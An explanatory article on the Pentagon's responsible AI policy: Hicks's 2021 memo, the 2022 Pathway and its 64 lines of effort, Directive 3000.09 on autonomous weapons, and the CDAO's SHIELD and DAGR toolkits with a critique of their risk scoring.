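# Kathleen Hicks's 2021 responsible AI memo and the Pentagon's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway

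## What did Hicks's 2021 memo order, and why?

On 26 May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then the US deputy secretary of defense, signed a three-page memorandum ordering the Department of Defense to put its five ethical principles for artificial intelligence (AI) into practice. The department (the Pentagon, called the Department of War in 2026 documents) had adopted the principles the year before. It uses the term "responsible AI" for designing, developing, deploying and using AI in line with them. Hicks also set up a group of officers and officials to plan the work. Their plan, the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, came out in June 2022 and assigned 64 tasks to named offices.

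As deputy secretary, Hicks was the department's second in command and could give instructions to nearly every part of it. She addressed the memo to senior Pentagon leaders, the commanders of the combatant commands (the headquarters that run military operations by region or function) and the heads of the defense agencies. The deputy secretary used the same powers in an early 2022 order, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*. That order named the acting head of a new office, required a review by 1 May of who held authority over data and AI, and called for a draft charter by 1 June. The 2021 memo also gave instructions and set deadlines, but it provided no money.

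Hicks put the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in charge of coordination. The department had created the JAIC in June 2018 to coordinate its scattered AI work, according to defense analyst Megan Lamberth in RSIS's *Putting Principles into Practice* (2022). By 2021, the JAIC's leaders were shifting its focus from building AI products to preparing the rest of the department to use them. The JAIC already had a subcommittee on responsible AI, with about 50 members from all the major parts of the department, which had met monthly since March 2020, according to Defense One's *DoD Outlines Tenets of Responsible Artificial Intelligence*. The department closed the JAIC in 2022 and gave its work to a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO), according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal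 agencies for Congress.

### The five principles

The principles came from the Defense Innovation Board, a committee of outside technology experts that advises the secretary of defense. The board proposed them in October 2019, and the department adopted them on 21 February 2020 and announced them three days later. The board's supporting paper, *AI Principles*, explains what the board meant by them. The department changed the wording in several places before adopting the principles, and some changes narrowed the commitment.

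*Responsible* means that personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. If a commander orders her operators to use software that suggests targets, the decision to strike is still hers. In the board's view, she can answer for that decision only if she has been trained on the system and knows how it behaves. The board had also wanted people to answer for the "outcomes" of AI, but the department dropped that word.

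*Equitable* means taking deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias. The board's example is software that helps choose service members for promotion, which may repeat past bias if it learns from biased historical records. The board avoided the word "fair" because the military does not want fair fights. It also held that some bias is desirable, as in a targeting system deliberately made better at finding enemy combatants and sparing civilians.

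*Traceable* means that the relevant personnel understand how a system works and how it was built, and that an auditor can examine its methods, data sources and documentation. A log of who used the system and for what purpose is one practical way to support this. If an intelligence unit borrows a model built for another task, an auditor can find that use in the log.

*Reliable* means that each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. For example, in Maven, a Pentagon project that detects objects in imagery and video, a model's good results on desert footage do not show that it will work on footage of forest or sea. The board added that feeding new data to an existing model in effect creates a new model, which needs checking again, and that older test methods are insufficient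 for systems that keep learning in the field.

*Governable* means that a system does its intended job while people can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and can disengage or deactivate the system if it misbehaves. An uncrewed vehicle that strays outside the conditions its designers planned for might halt or contact a human operator for guidance. The board was especially worried about AI systems reacting to an adversary's systems faster than people could de-escalate, and it compared the remedy to the circuit breakers that stop trading on a stock exchange. Its draft referred to "escalatory" behavior and "human or automated" shutdown, but the adopted text left out both phrases.

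The U.S. Department of Defense's February 2020 announcement, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, named the JAIC as the focal point for implementing these aims, but it listed no tasks, gave no office a particular job and set no dates. The Next Web's *Pentagon unveils toothless ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020) called the proposals hazy and short of detail on how they would apply to the battlefield. *A Common Language for Responsible AI*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, was milder, saying that the principles had shaped the department's thinking but were "not quite sufficient" as a guide to developing, buying and operating AI. The board had made twelve recommendations for follow-up work, including a method for sorting AI uses by risk and a senior committee reporting to the deputy secretary.

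### What the memo required

Hicks restated the five principles in U.S. Department of Defense's *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021), to give the memo its full title, and confirmed that they cover AI "of any scale", for business as well as for war. She then set six areas of work, which she called foundational tenets:

- Governance. The department as a whole, and each component (a major part such as a military service, a combatant command or a defense agency), needs a structure for oversight and accountability, along with clear policies and incentives to take up responsible AI.
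- Warfighter trust. Troops need education and training, and the department needs a testing framework that includes live monitoring, measures of how confident an algorithm is in its output, and feedback from users.
- Product and acquisition lifecycle. Program offices need tools, policies and guidance for managing risk at every stage of an AI product's life, including its purchase.
- Requirements validation. Responsible AI belongs in the formal statements of what a new system must do, including those that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a senior military body, approves for the whole force.
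- Responsible AI ecosystem. The department should work with other agencies, universities, companies and allies, and promote international norms.
- Workforce. The department must recruit, train and keep people who understand responsible AI.

The tenets on acquisition and requirements most directly affect what the department buys. A contractor builds what the requirement and the contract specify, so an ethical principle that appears in neither is easy to ignore. Within two weeks of the memo, the law firm Perkins Coie told clients in *DoD Policy Calls for “Responsible AI” in Defense Procurements of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) to expect the principles in contract terms and in the scoring of bids, and pointed out that the JAIC had already written them into some of its own purchases. The potential reach was large, since the department counted more than 600 AI efforts at the time and the Biden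 administration was asking Congress for $874 million for AI in the 2022 defense budget.

The tenets still lacked detail, and Hicks left a new body, the Responsible AI Working Council, to supply it. She required representatives from the military departments, the Joint Staff, US Special Operations Command and the offices of six under secretaries, whose responsibilities run from policy and intelligence to personnel and the budget. The general counsel, the inspector general, the chief information officer and the chief data officer also had to send representatives, as did the offices for cost assessment, operational testing, and privacy and civil liberties. Other components could join if the JAIC approved. The council thus brought the people who wanted to build an AI project together with the lawyers, testers and budget staff, any of whom could delay it.

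The Council's members were to be of grade O-6, which is a colonel or a Navy captain, or the civilian equivalent. Officials at that level can speak for their office in a drafting session but probably can't commit its money or overrule its chief. The Defense Innovation Board had recommended a senior committee with more authority, which would report directly to the deputy secretary and check that AI projects complied with the principles. Hicks's Council worked through the director of the JAIC, and its task was to plan and advise. She described it as an "initial" body and asked its members to propose their future role, but the Council later lapsed.

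The work came with a timetable, counted in most cases from the date of signature:

| Action | Time allowed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Offices name their members | 14 days | 9 June 2021 |
| JAIC trains the members | 30 days after they are named | by 9 July 2021 |
| Council submits first version of the Pathway | 90 days | 24 August 2021 |
| Council reports on acquisition | 120 days | 23 September 2021 |
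| Council presents a plan for workforce talent | fixed date | 1 October 2021 |
| Council submits final Pathway | 150 days | 23 October 2021 |

The acquisition report was to cover how the department could include responsible AI in its purchasing requirements and supply-chain risk checks. The workforce presentation, for a separate council under the deputy secretary, was to identify the skills that a group of responsible AI experts would need. Hicks wanted the Pathway to contain "executable and practical actions", with timelines and, where appropriate, metrics.

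The department released the Pathway on 22 June 2022, eight months after the final deadline. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* and FedScoop's *Pentagon unveils long-awaited plan for implementing ‘responsible AI’* both called it "long-awaited", but neither gave a reason for the delay, and the department does not seem to have given one publicly. The most likely cause is reorganization. In December 2021 the department announced the CDAO post, which was to align the JAIC's work with that of other offices, and it spent part of the first half of 2022 settling who had authority over what. But the October deadline had already passed by then, so the reorganization may explain the length of the delay better than its start.

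The number of offices involved may also have slowed the work. A month before the release, Jane Pinelis, a senior official for AI testing, told Defense One (2022) that responsible AI was "kind of, everybody's job in the department", with parts involving allies, purchasing and development. Michael Horowitz, who directed policy on emerging capabilities, said in the same report that adopting AI and autonomous technology faster required budget support and centralized leadership, and that the Pentagon was still working on both.

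### Trust as a route to speed

Hicks defended the effort largely on military grounds. She wrote in the memo that a "trusted ecosystem" would strengthen the force as well as build confidence among troops and the public. Four weeks later, on 22 June 2021, she explained her reasoning in a speech, which the U.S. Department of Defense summarized in *Hicks Announces New Artificial Intelligence Initiative*. She said operators have to trust an AI system's output, commanders have to trust its legal and ethical footing, and the American people have to trust the values behind it. On this view, if any of these groups withholds its trust, the system goes unused or loses support, however good the technology. Testing, training and monitoring therefore speed adoption by giving people grounds for trust. In the Pathway, which Hicks also signed, the department states explicitly that trust speeds adoption by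 overcoming hesitancy.

She wanted to move quickly herself. According to the JAIC's *2021 DoD AI Symposium* (2021), she warned the same audience that China was the department's "pacing challenge" and that China saw AI as a way to surpass the US military. In the speech, she also launched a program to send data teams to all 11 combatant commands, followed by visiting technical experts to help them automate their work.

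The argument assumes that distrust was a main reason the Pentagon was slow to adopt AI. Hicks gave no evidence for this in the memo, and there were other possible reasons. Lamberth, drawing on a February 2022 GAO report, listed talent shortages, lengthy acquisition and a lack of usable data, none of which more trust among soldiers would fix. People can also rely on a poor system or refuse a good one. Adoption speeds up with their confidence whether or not the system deserves it, so fast adoption would not by itself show that the safeguards were working. Hicks did address the difference between trust and trustworthiness, since her tenet on warfighter trust required AI to be both "trusted and trustworthy".

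The more common doubt was about time. Tests, reviews and documentation take staff and months, and a rival that skips them may field its systems first. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, described the Pentagon in June 2022 as "racing against competitors with less cautious approaches". The Defense Innovation Board had expressed a similar worry in 2019, noting that the military already uses weapons that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that requiring a complete off switch in every AI system could hold the department to a stricter standard than before.

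Pinelis answered that the United States would never field a system quickly at the expense of making sure that it was safe, secure and effective, and that responsible AI was "an asymmetric advantage over our adversaries". Pinelis thus conceded that speed and safety can conflict, and put safety first, but denied that they conflict in the long run. Nobody yet had the evidence to support that denial. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial companies, gave a more concrete answer. It published its own responsible AI guidelines in November 2021 and, as the 960th Cyberspace Wing's *Defense Innovation Unit Publishes 'Responsible AI Guidelines'* reports, expected to speed programs up by making teams agree on goals, risks and trade-offs at the outset. This is plausible, because a basic flaw usually costs more to fix when a team finds it late. But it was an aim rather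 than a measured result, and the unit wrote the guidelines only for its own programs.

The best answer was probably the board's advice, given before Hicks took office, that the department adopt mature AI quickly where little could go wrong and save heavy scrutiny for uses that were less proven or could do serious harm. Hicks's memo calls for risk management in general terms but does not scale scrutiny to risk. Because the memo applies to every AI system in the department, from office software to autonomous vehicles, much depended on how the Council would divide its work among them.

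## What did the 2022 Pathway assign, to whom, and with what force?

The Working Council divided the work by subject and office rather than by the harm a system could do. The 47-page Pathway groups 64 tasks, called lines of effort, under Hicks's six tenets and assigns each task to one or more offices. The CDAO was to write guidance and policy centrally, and the components were to carry out most of it. CDAO officials described this arrangement to GAO as federated and collaborative.

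The CDAO might publish a method for testing software that recognizes vehicles in aerial images, but the Army would still have to find the testers, pay them and act on the results. This split makes sense because the Army knows its own equipment, and a small central office could hardly examine every project in a department that reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026. But it also meant that the people whose main job was responsible AI did not control most of its funding.

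### The CDAO and the reporting chain

The CDAO's office combined the JAIC with the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers, and the office of the chief data officer. Under its charter, the CDAO has the main responsibility for policy on developing and deploying AI, and provides services such as training. According to FCW, Diane Staheli led the office's responsible AI work when the Pathway came out. Pinelis gave executive guidance as head of a directorate that covered both responsible AI and testing. Combining the two made sense, since applying the principle that AI should be reliable is largely a matter of testing.

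Each component had to name or hire a responsible AI lead, which GAO lists among the first tasks the department completed. The leads reported to the Working Council. The Working Council sat below the CDAO's governing council, which met at four-star level, the highest rank now in use, and the deputy secretary was above both. If, for example, a Navy lead could not get a system tested because the only suitable data belonged to the Air Force, the Working Council could try to arrange a loan of the data. If that failed, the four-star council could take up the dispute, and the deputy secretary could settle it.

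The leads also had two reporting deadlines. Within six months of the plan's approval, they were to report "any perceived significant barriers" to meeting its requirements, including problems with infrastructure, hardware and software. Within a year, they were to send the CDAO their best examples of AI use, along with failure modes and ways of reducing risk. The reports on failures were probably the more valuable, because components could learn from one another's mistakes, but components also had the most reason to tone them down.

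This chain worked only if the councils met and the deputy secretary listened to the CDAO. The Working Council later stopped meeting for a time. The CDAO reported directly to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the department had the CDAO report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead, adding one more official to the chain for disputes about responsible AI.

### The 64 lines of effort

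The table shows how many lines fall under each tenet, with examples. The last column lists the offices with the most authority over each subject. In several cases, those offices are outside the CDAO.

| Tenet | Lines | Examples | Offices with authority over the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | 16 | 1.1.1, staff the responsible AI office; 1.1.3, metrics; 1.1.6, channels for reporting concerns | CDAO |
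| Warfighter trust | 10 | 2.1.1, testing framework | CDAO; under secretary for research and engineering; director of operational testing |
| Product and acquisition lifecycle | 9 | 3.1.1, contract language | Under secretary for acquisition and sustainment |
| Requirements validation | 4 | 4.1.1, joint requirements | Joint Staff |
| Responsible AI ecosystem | 12 | 5.3.1, work with allies | Under secretary for policy |
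| Workforce | 13 | 6.2.1, training | CDAO; under secretary for personnel and readiness |

Much of the rest of the Pathway depended on line 1.1.1, because the CDAO's responsible AI staff were to support everyone else. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an account of GAO's findings, reports that a 2023 memo authorized ten positions, including one for an AI ethicist. The office had filled three of them by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

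The choice of metrics in line 1.1.3 matters because the number of leads a department has appointed or courses it has run doesn't show whether its AI has become safer or more reliable. Line 1.1.6 deals with how people who notice a fault can reach those who can fix it. An analyst who sees that a program keeps mistaking farm trucks for missile launchers, for example, may be several organizations away from the office that bought it.

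Under warfighter trust, line 2.1.1 calls for a testing framework. Without one, two services could test the same software on different images, set different pass marks and get results that nobody can compare. This is difficult to fix because several offices share authority over testing. The CDAO issues guidance on testing AI in weapons, the under secretary for research and engineering oversees tests during development, and the director of operational testing oversees standards for tests in realistic conditions.

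In a purchase, the joint requirements in line 4.1.1 come first, when the military decides what it needs. For example, it could require that an operator be able to stop an uncrewed boat within a set number of seconds. The contract language in line 3.1.1 then turns such requirements into duties for the seller, and a standard clause means each program office doesn't have to negotiate its own. The two tenets that contain these lines have only 13 of the 64 lines between them, but one good clause in every AI contract could have more effect than a dozen lines on outreach.

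Line 6.2.1, on training, built on the education strategy that the JAIC had published in September 2020. CDAO's announcement of the plan, *Department's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway Maps the Journey* (2022), states that personnel "at every level" had received responsible AI training since then, but does not give the number trained or describe what they learned.

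### Deadlines, money and the case for flexibility

Hicks had asked for timelines and, where appropriate, metrics. FCW reported that each tenet came with estimated timelines, but the Council let most owners set their own deadlines. An office that sets its own deadline can move it, which leaves outsiders little basis for calling the work late. The Council also left the components to identify the money, people and expertise they would need. A service chief without enough money for both a delayed aircraft and a responsible AI team could therefore formally comply with the plan while putting very little money into it.

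The Council avoided uniform rules. It argued in the Pathway that needs vary with the maturity of a technology and the setting in which people use it, and that flexibility leaves more room for new ideas. For example, checks designed for a program that sorts invoices would miss dangers in one that helps to identify targets, while checks strict enough for targeting would needlessly delay the invoice program by months.

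The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium*, an essay from a center at West Point on the department's approach, describes the principles as guidance for everyone who works on a system, including engineers, lawyers, buyers, testers and troops, rather than as rules that a single review can enforce. This view has some merit, because a review looks at a system on one occasion, and the system's data, users and surroundings may change afterward. Engineers may also stop thinking about ethics if everyone expects the reviewers to deal with it.

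These are good arguments for varying the checks, but they do little to justify open deadlines. The department could have let each service choose how to test and still set a deadline for all of them to have a method in place. Flexibility also doesn't explain why the components had to find the money themselves. More likely, the Council's members were too junior to promise funding, and a plan with firm dates and costs would have taken even longer to agree on.

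### Weapons and Directive 3000.09

The plan is most cautious in line 1.4.1, where the Council asked whether the department needed an ethics review for AI systems used in warfighting, but did not order one. The department does not seem to have published an answer. The Lieber Institute essay suggests that some people close to the work were wary of relying on a review, but a review may well be insufficient and still be worth having.

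Line 1.4.2 had a firmer result because it led into existing weapons policy. On 25 January 2023, a new version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect with Hicks's approval, replacing one from 2012. The Pathway had let most of those responsible for its tasks set their own pace, but the directive is binding on the whole department. It requires that AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be consistent with the ethical principles and the Pathway, from design through use.

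The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator can step in to stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons, such as a drone that uses AI to find and attack tanks by itself, before the department may begin formal development and again before it may put them into service. Before development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that plans are in place to keep the weapon's AI consistent with the principles and the Pathway. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces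 the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials must verify that the AI's actual deployment and use will be consistent with both. They also check such things as the testing, the operators' training and the legal review.

For autonomous weapons, this comes close to the ethics review that appeared in line 1.4.1 only as a question. But the exceptions are broad. If an operator selects each tank for the drone to attack, the weapon is semi-autonomous and doesn't need the senior review. Supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting down incoming missiles are also exempt, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. The general rule on consistency still covers all of these, but it has to be enforced through the ordinary purchasing process.

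The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. That probably excludes software that only recommends targets to a planning staff, even though a bad recommendation can also lead to a strike on the wrong building.

The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Even then, AI in weapons must be consistent with the principles and the Pathway, but a waiver would bypass the officials best placed to check that it is.

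It is also unclear what it means for a weapon to be consistent with the Pathway, which is mostly a list of jobs for offices. It is hard to see how a drone could be consistent with an instruction to hire staff or draft a contract clause. Hicks's directive partly addresses this by having the CDAO and the under secretary for research and engineering work out "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles and the Pathway into effect. It also takes its definition of "robust AI" from the Pathway and requires that AI in weapons hold up in real conditions and against enemy attempts to deceive it, both of which a tester can measure. How much the rest of the duty demands depends on how well the two offices write the requirements.

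Advocates and experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 version turned a vague review process into a clear procedure, with a flowchart and a working group to help program offices through it, but imposed no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) was concerned about secrecy. It cited a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review under the 2012 rules. When Human Rights Watch asked about this in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual weapons. Perhaps no weapon had needed the review, or the reviews took place in secret. Either way, outsiders cannot tell how strictly the senior officials apply the principles.

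The boundary between the two kinds of weapon has since been disputed. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the push to put AI into weapons had exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means, and called for an update to the definitions. The dispute matters for the Pathway because those definitions determine which weapons go before the senior officials.

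### The ecosystem tenet abroad

The best-known international step related to the ecosystem tenet was the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the US government launched at The Hague in February 2023. Its ideas are close to the department's own. States that endorse it agree that military AI must comply with international law and that people within a responsible chain of command must be accountable for its use. By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed it, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. The declaration is not legally binding. Because the State Department played a leading part in it, the Pathway deserves only some of the credit.

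American support for such agreements later weakened. At a separate summit on military AI in February 2026, about a third of the countries attending agreed to a new declaration on how to govern AI in warfare. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) reports that the United States and China declined to join. Several delegates said tensions between Washington and its European allies had made some other countries hesitate to sign.

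## How do the toolkits work?

The Pathway's most visible domestic product was the Responsible AI Toolkit, a public website of questions, templates and software tools for teams that build or buy AI. The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), the notice of its release on 14 November 2023, describes it as a "key deliverable" of the Pathway. The toolkit's core is SHIELD, a six-step assessment that follows a project from the first idea to retirement. A companion guide, DAGR, covers how to score risks. The CDAO wanted the two to turn broad principles into things a team can measure.

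### A drone project in six steps

Suppose an Army team wants software that finds vehicles in drone video and marks those that look military for an analyst to check. The team starts by *setting foundations*. According to CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, the team looks for lessons from similar projects, including records of past incidents, and finds the laws and policies that apply. It then puts the analysts' needs into engineering terms. "Find trucks parked under trees" might become a minimum share of such trucks that the software must detect from a given height. The team also lists what could go wrong, including unplanned uses, and decides when a person must approve the software's output.

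The main worries become statements of concern. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit* describes each statement as one or two sentences on a risk or an opportunity, with its estimated impact and likelihood. A statement for the drone project might read, "The software may mark civilian trucks as military in terrain that its training footage did not cover." The team ranks the statements and proposes a remedy for each. CDAO's *Examples of statements of concern* includes the risk that users will adapt a system to new purposes, and suggests appointing people to watch for this. The team updates the statements at later steps, so a worry from the first month should still be on the list when the software reaches a unit.

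*Honing operationalizations* means deciding how to measure all this. Say the test footage contains 100 military trucks, and the software raises 150 alerts, 90 of them correct. It has found 90 percent of the trucks, but 40 percent of its alerts are wrong. The team has to decide whether missed trucks or false alarms matter more. False alarms are tolerable if an analyst checks every alert, but they would be far more dangerous if the alerts went straight into a strike plan. The CDAO also has teams check whether their data match the conditions of use and whether AI suits the task. Its *Executive Summary* places the suitability check in the third of seven stages, before the team builds or buys anything, when it can still drop AI at little cost.

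The team then *improves and innovates*, perhaps by adding footage of forest and snow. If it is buying the software, much of this step concerns the contract. The CDAO's questions cover data formats that could tie the department to one vendor, who is responsible for a failure, and access for auditors. Unless the contract lets the Army examine the model, the Army might never learn why the model confuses two kinds of truck.

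Testers *evaluate* the software by examining the whole chain from camera to output. The CDAO wants the tests to cover natural disturbances, deliberate attacks and human error, so testers might try blurred video, vehicles painted to fool the model, and a tired operator. They then run the software on the hardware that troops will use, and check whether training has taught the analysts the software's limits.

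For *Logging*, the CDAO has teams file test results and set up incident reports, audits and a procedure for finding the root cause of a failure. It also asks what protection whistleblowers have. Most of this has to be in place before the software enters service.

Once it does, the team moves on to *detecting* problems through continuous monitoring. Accuracy may fall when the season changes, and analysts may lose the skill of spotting vehicles themselves. The CDAO calls for a way to switch off or roll back a malfunctioning system, conditions for retiring it, and a record of near misses so that other projects can learn from them.

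### Who answers the questions, and who sets the pass mark

A program manager could not answer all of this alone, so the CDAO tagged each item with the people it concerns. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) defines five kinds of involvement. The *responsible* person does the work, and the *accountable* person gives final approval. Others *support* the work, are *consulted* before a decision, or are kept *informed*. For a test of the drone software in snow, a testing specialist might do the work and the program manager approve it, while a data scientist helps, a lawyer advises and the mission commander receives a report. Each of them can filter the website to show only their own items. In a very small team, however, one person may hold several roles and end up approving their own work.

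Some questions are labeled "gate", meaning the team should address them before moving to the next stage. The gates are recommendations, and many have no fixed pass mark. The CDAO lets each project choose suitable measures and thresholds because the project knows its own field. But this means the people who most want to pass a gate also set the threshold for passing. The CDAO promised guidance on benchmarks for common uses, which would give outsiders something to compare a team's choice with.

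### Turning "governable" into a test

Testing whether AI is governable is difficult because the principle concerns what happens when a system meets something unexpected. CDAO's *What is Responsible AI (RAI)?* works through an example project much like the Army's and suggests using software that estimates how competent a system is to judge a particular case. One method, uncertainty quantification, measures how far to trust each output. If the drone software reports 80 percent confidence in each of 100 detections, about 80 of them should be right. Another method, out-of-distribution detection, flags inputs that are unlike the training data.

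The second method matters because a model may give a confident answer even when a scene is completely new to it. If its training footage shows only desert, it may label a snow-covered tractor a missile launcher. An out-of-distribution detector can compare a numerical summary of each new frame with summaries of the training frames and flag the frame when the difference exceeds a set limit. To test the detector, the team could run it on 1,000 frames of snow and 1,000 of desert. If it flags 900 of the snow frames and 50 of the desert ones, it catches 90 percent of the unfamiliar scenes and raises false alarms on 5 percent of the familiar ones. The team can write both figures into a requirement and decide what should follow a flag, such as hiding the label until an analyst has looked at the frame.

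A lower limit would catch more of the snow but also flag more of the desert, and analysts who see too many false alarms tend to ignore the real ones. The test also does little to catch mistakes on familiar terrain, since a good decoy in the desert may look normal to the detector. The CDAO presents these tools as covering only part of the principle. The ability to shut a system down needs its own test, such as timing how long an operator takes to stop the software.

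The CDAO's *RAI Tools List* has about 70 tools for jobs like these. Most are open-source programs that anyone can download. The CDAO lists them as examples without endorsing them, and tells personnel to get the usual approval before using them.

### Scoring risk with DAGR

CDAO's *Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR)* gives teams a method for scoring risks. The assessors first agree on what counts as a minor, modest, major or extreme consequence. They then rate each risk as very unlikely (up to about 20 percent), unlikely (21 to 50), likely (51 to 80) or very likely (81 to 100). A table converts the consequence and probability ratings into a score.

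Each risk also falls into one of six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic or sustainability. For the drone project, a camera fault would be technological, and a host government's objection to the flights would be political. The CDAO recommends addressing data problems first, because better security or a better model can't make up for bad footage.

In the CDAO's example, a social risk that is likely and would have an extreme consequence scores 12. The team finds a measure that makes the event very unlikely but no less serious, and the score falls to 4. Both scores are consistent with multiplying likelihood by consequence, where likely counts as 3, very unlikely as 1 and extreme as 4. The team rescores every risk this way and adds up the remaining scores under each factor.

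The assessors take a further step when one system depends on another. Suppose the drone software relies on a second AI program to sharpen the video. The assessors estimate the strength of that dependence as a percentage, though the CDAO does not explain how. If it is 30 percent, and the sharpening program has a remaining social total of 7, they add 7 × 0.30 = 2.1 to the drone software's social total. If each program depends on the other, they repeat the calculation in the other direction with a separate percentage.

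The decision maker then chooses what level of risk to accept. The CDAO's sample rule has three conditions: every risk scores below 6, there is no risk of human or environmental harm, and the total for each factor is below 30.

This arithmetic can hide serious dangers. "Very unlikely" covers everything up to about 20 percent, so an extreme outcome scores 4 and passes the numerical limit whether its chance is one in five or one in a thousand. The totals do not solve the problem, because seven such risks under one factor add up to 28, still below 30. If each had a 20 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one extreme outcome would be 79 percent.

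The condition on harm would stop many of these cases, but an enemy might still steal the model, or the software might fail throughout a campaign, without directly injuring anyone. Read literally, the condition is also too strict for much of the department's work. Every armed drone carries some risk of human harm, so commanders would have to reinterpret the condition or drop it.

The totals also grow with the number of risks on the list. A careful team that finds ten operational risks scoring 3 each reaches 30 and fails, while a careless team that finds only five of them in the same software scores 15 and passes. Teams could also lower their totals by merging two entries into one.

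The CDAO answers much of this criticism by presenting DAGR as a guide to discussion, saying that its questions are not "go/no-go criteria", and offering the acceptance rule only as an example. The scores have some value when used that way, because if one officer scores a risk at 4 and another scores it at 12, they will have to explain their reasons. But the CDAO also advises teams to refer a system to a higher level if it misses the chosen thresholds. A senior official may therefore never see a grave risk that has a low score, even if nobody treats the score as a verdict. A simple fix would be to refer every extreme risk upward, whatever its probability.

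### The other guides

The department already had a set of questions for AI teams before the Toolkit. The CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* lists the Defense Innovation Unit's 2021 guidelines and worksheets among the Toolkit's foundations, along with a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The CDAO extended the unit's approach to any AI project in the department and added the roles and the list of tools.

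In May 2024 the CDAO published its Test and Evaluation Strategy Frameworks, which cover methods for testing AI, the subject of the Pathway's line 2.1.1. The Toolkit needed such methods because SHIELD prompts a team to ask whether it has tested its software against an attack, and the answer means little without a sound way to run the test.

A toolkit for generative AI, which produces text, images or code, followed on 11 December 2024. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) describes it as a version of the original with new or modified questions and 33 additional tools. The toolkit opens with a screening guide to help teams decide whether they need generative AI. For example, a unit probably doesn't need it to count the trucks in a video but might need it to summarize a thousand patrol reports.

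### A voluntary tool with changing names

The CDAO describes the Toolkit as voluntary, without "any legal or policy authority," so a team can skip a gate or ignore the Toolkit entirely without breaking a rule. The CDAO hoped teams would use it anyway because the paperwork would help them through compulsory reviews, such as legal reviews, the security approval software needs before it can operate, and the checks on weapons under Directive 3000.09. Johnson and Hanna wanted to go further and use the directive as a model for writing similar requirements into other policies. Until that happens, ordinary projects that face few reviews have the least incentive to use the Toolkit.

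The CDAO released the Toolkit as a "minimum viable product", a basic first version to build on, and made many promises about later ones. CDAO's *Resources*, a list of its publications with entries up to January 2025, shows only some of them:

| Promised addition | What appeared publicly |
|---|---|
| Version for generative AI | Released in December 2024 |
| Short version with the most essential questions | A filter for gates by February 2024; a "rapid deployment" version by September 2025 |
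| Full risk framework based on DAGR, due in the third quarter of 2024 | Not on the list |
| Version for reviews under Directive 3000.09 | Not on the list |
| Version for acquisition, with standard contract language | Not on the list |

Some of the missing versions may exist inside the department. Johnson's *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (2025) mentions further versions for particular uses, a portal where teams can share tools and documents, and links to other standards, but does not make clear how much of this was finished. The website improved, and by September 2025 users could open accounts and work on an assessment together, according to CDAO's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence (RAI) Toolkit*.

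As that title shows, "responsible" had become "reliable" on the home page. A separate product page, CDAO's *Responsible AI (RAI) Toolkit*, still had the old name in February 2026 and called the Toolkit a minimum viable product. By August the page had become CDAO's *AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit*. The new text keeps the AI Ethical Principles but offers help with "potential risks" instead of "potential risks and ethical considerations". It no longer calls the Toolkit a minimum viable product, and it says the CDAO will update the Toolkit continuously.

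Somebody was still editing the Toolkit's page in 2026, but there is little public evidence of new content. In August 2026 the CDAO's *AI Assurance* page contained only a general description of the office and the words "Coming Soon". On 13 November the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office (Newsroom America, 2026, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*) and said that existing programs would continue. The announcement mentioned Maven and a data platform but not the Toolkit. The office's redesigned website now names only its two most senior officials (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*). This makes it harder for outsiders to find out who, if anyone, is in charge of the Toolkit.

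## Did Pentagon practice change?

According to the Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Annual Performance Report* (2025), the department had completed 54.69 percent of the Pathway by the end of September 2024, shortly before Hicks left office. Officials considered the target of 56 percent "essentially met". The department had finished 35 of the 64 lines of effort, one fewer than it needed to reach the target.

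Officials said their main achievements for the year were writing responsible AI into the department's planning guidance, setting up a department-wide group for people interested in the subject, and starting trials of the Toolkit. The planning guidance was probably the most useful, because it influences what the components ask for in their budgets. But none of the three shows that any AI system had become more reliable or easier to shut down.

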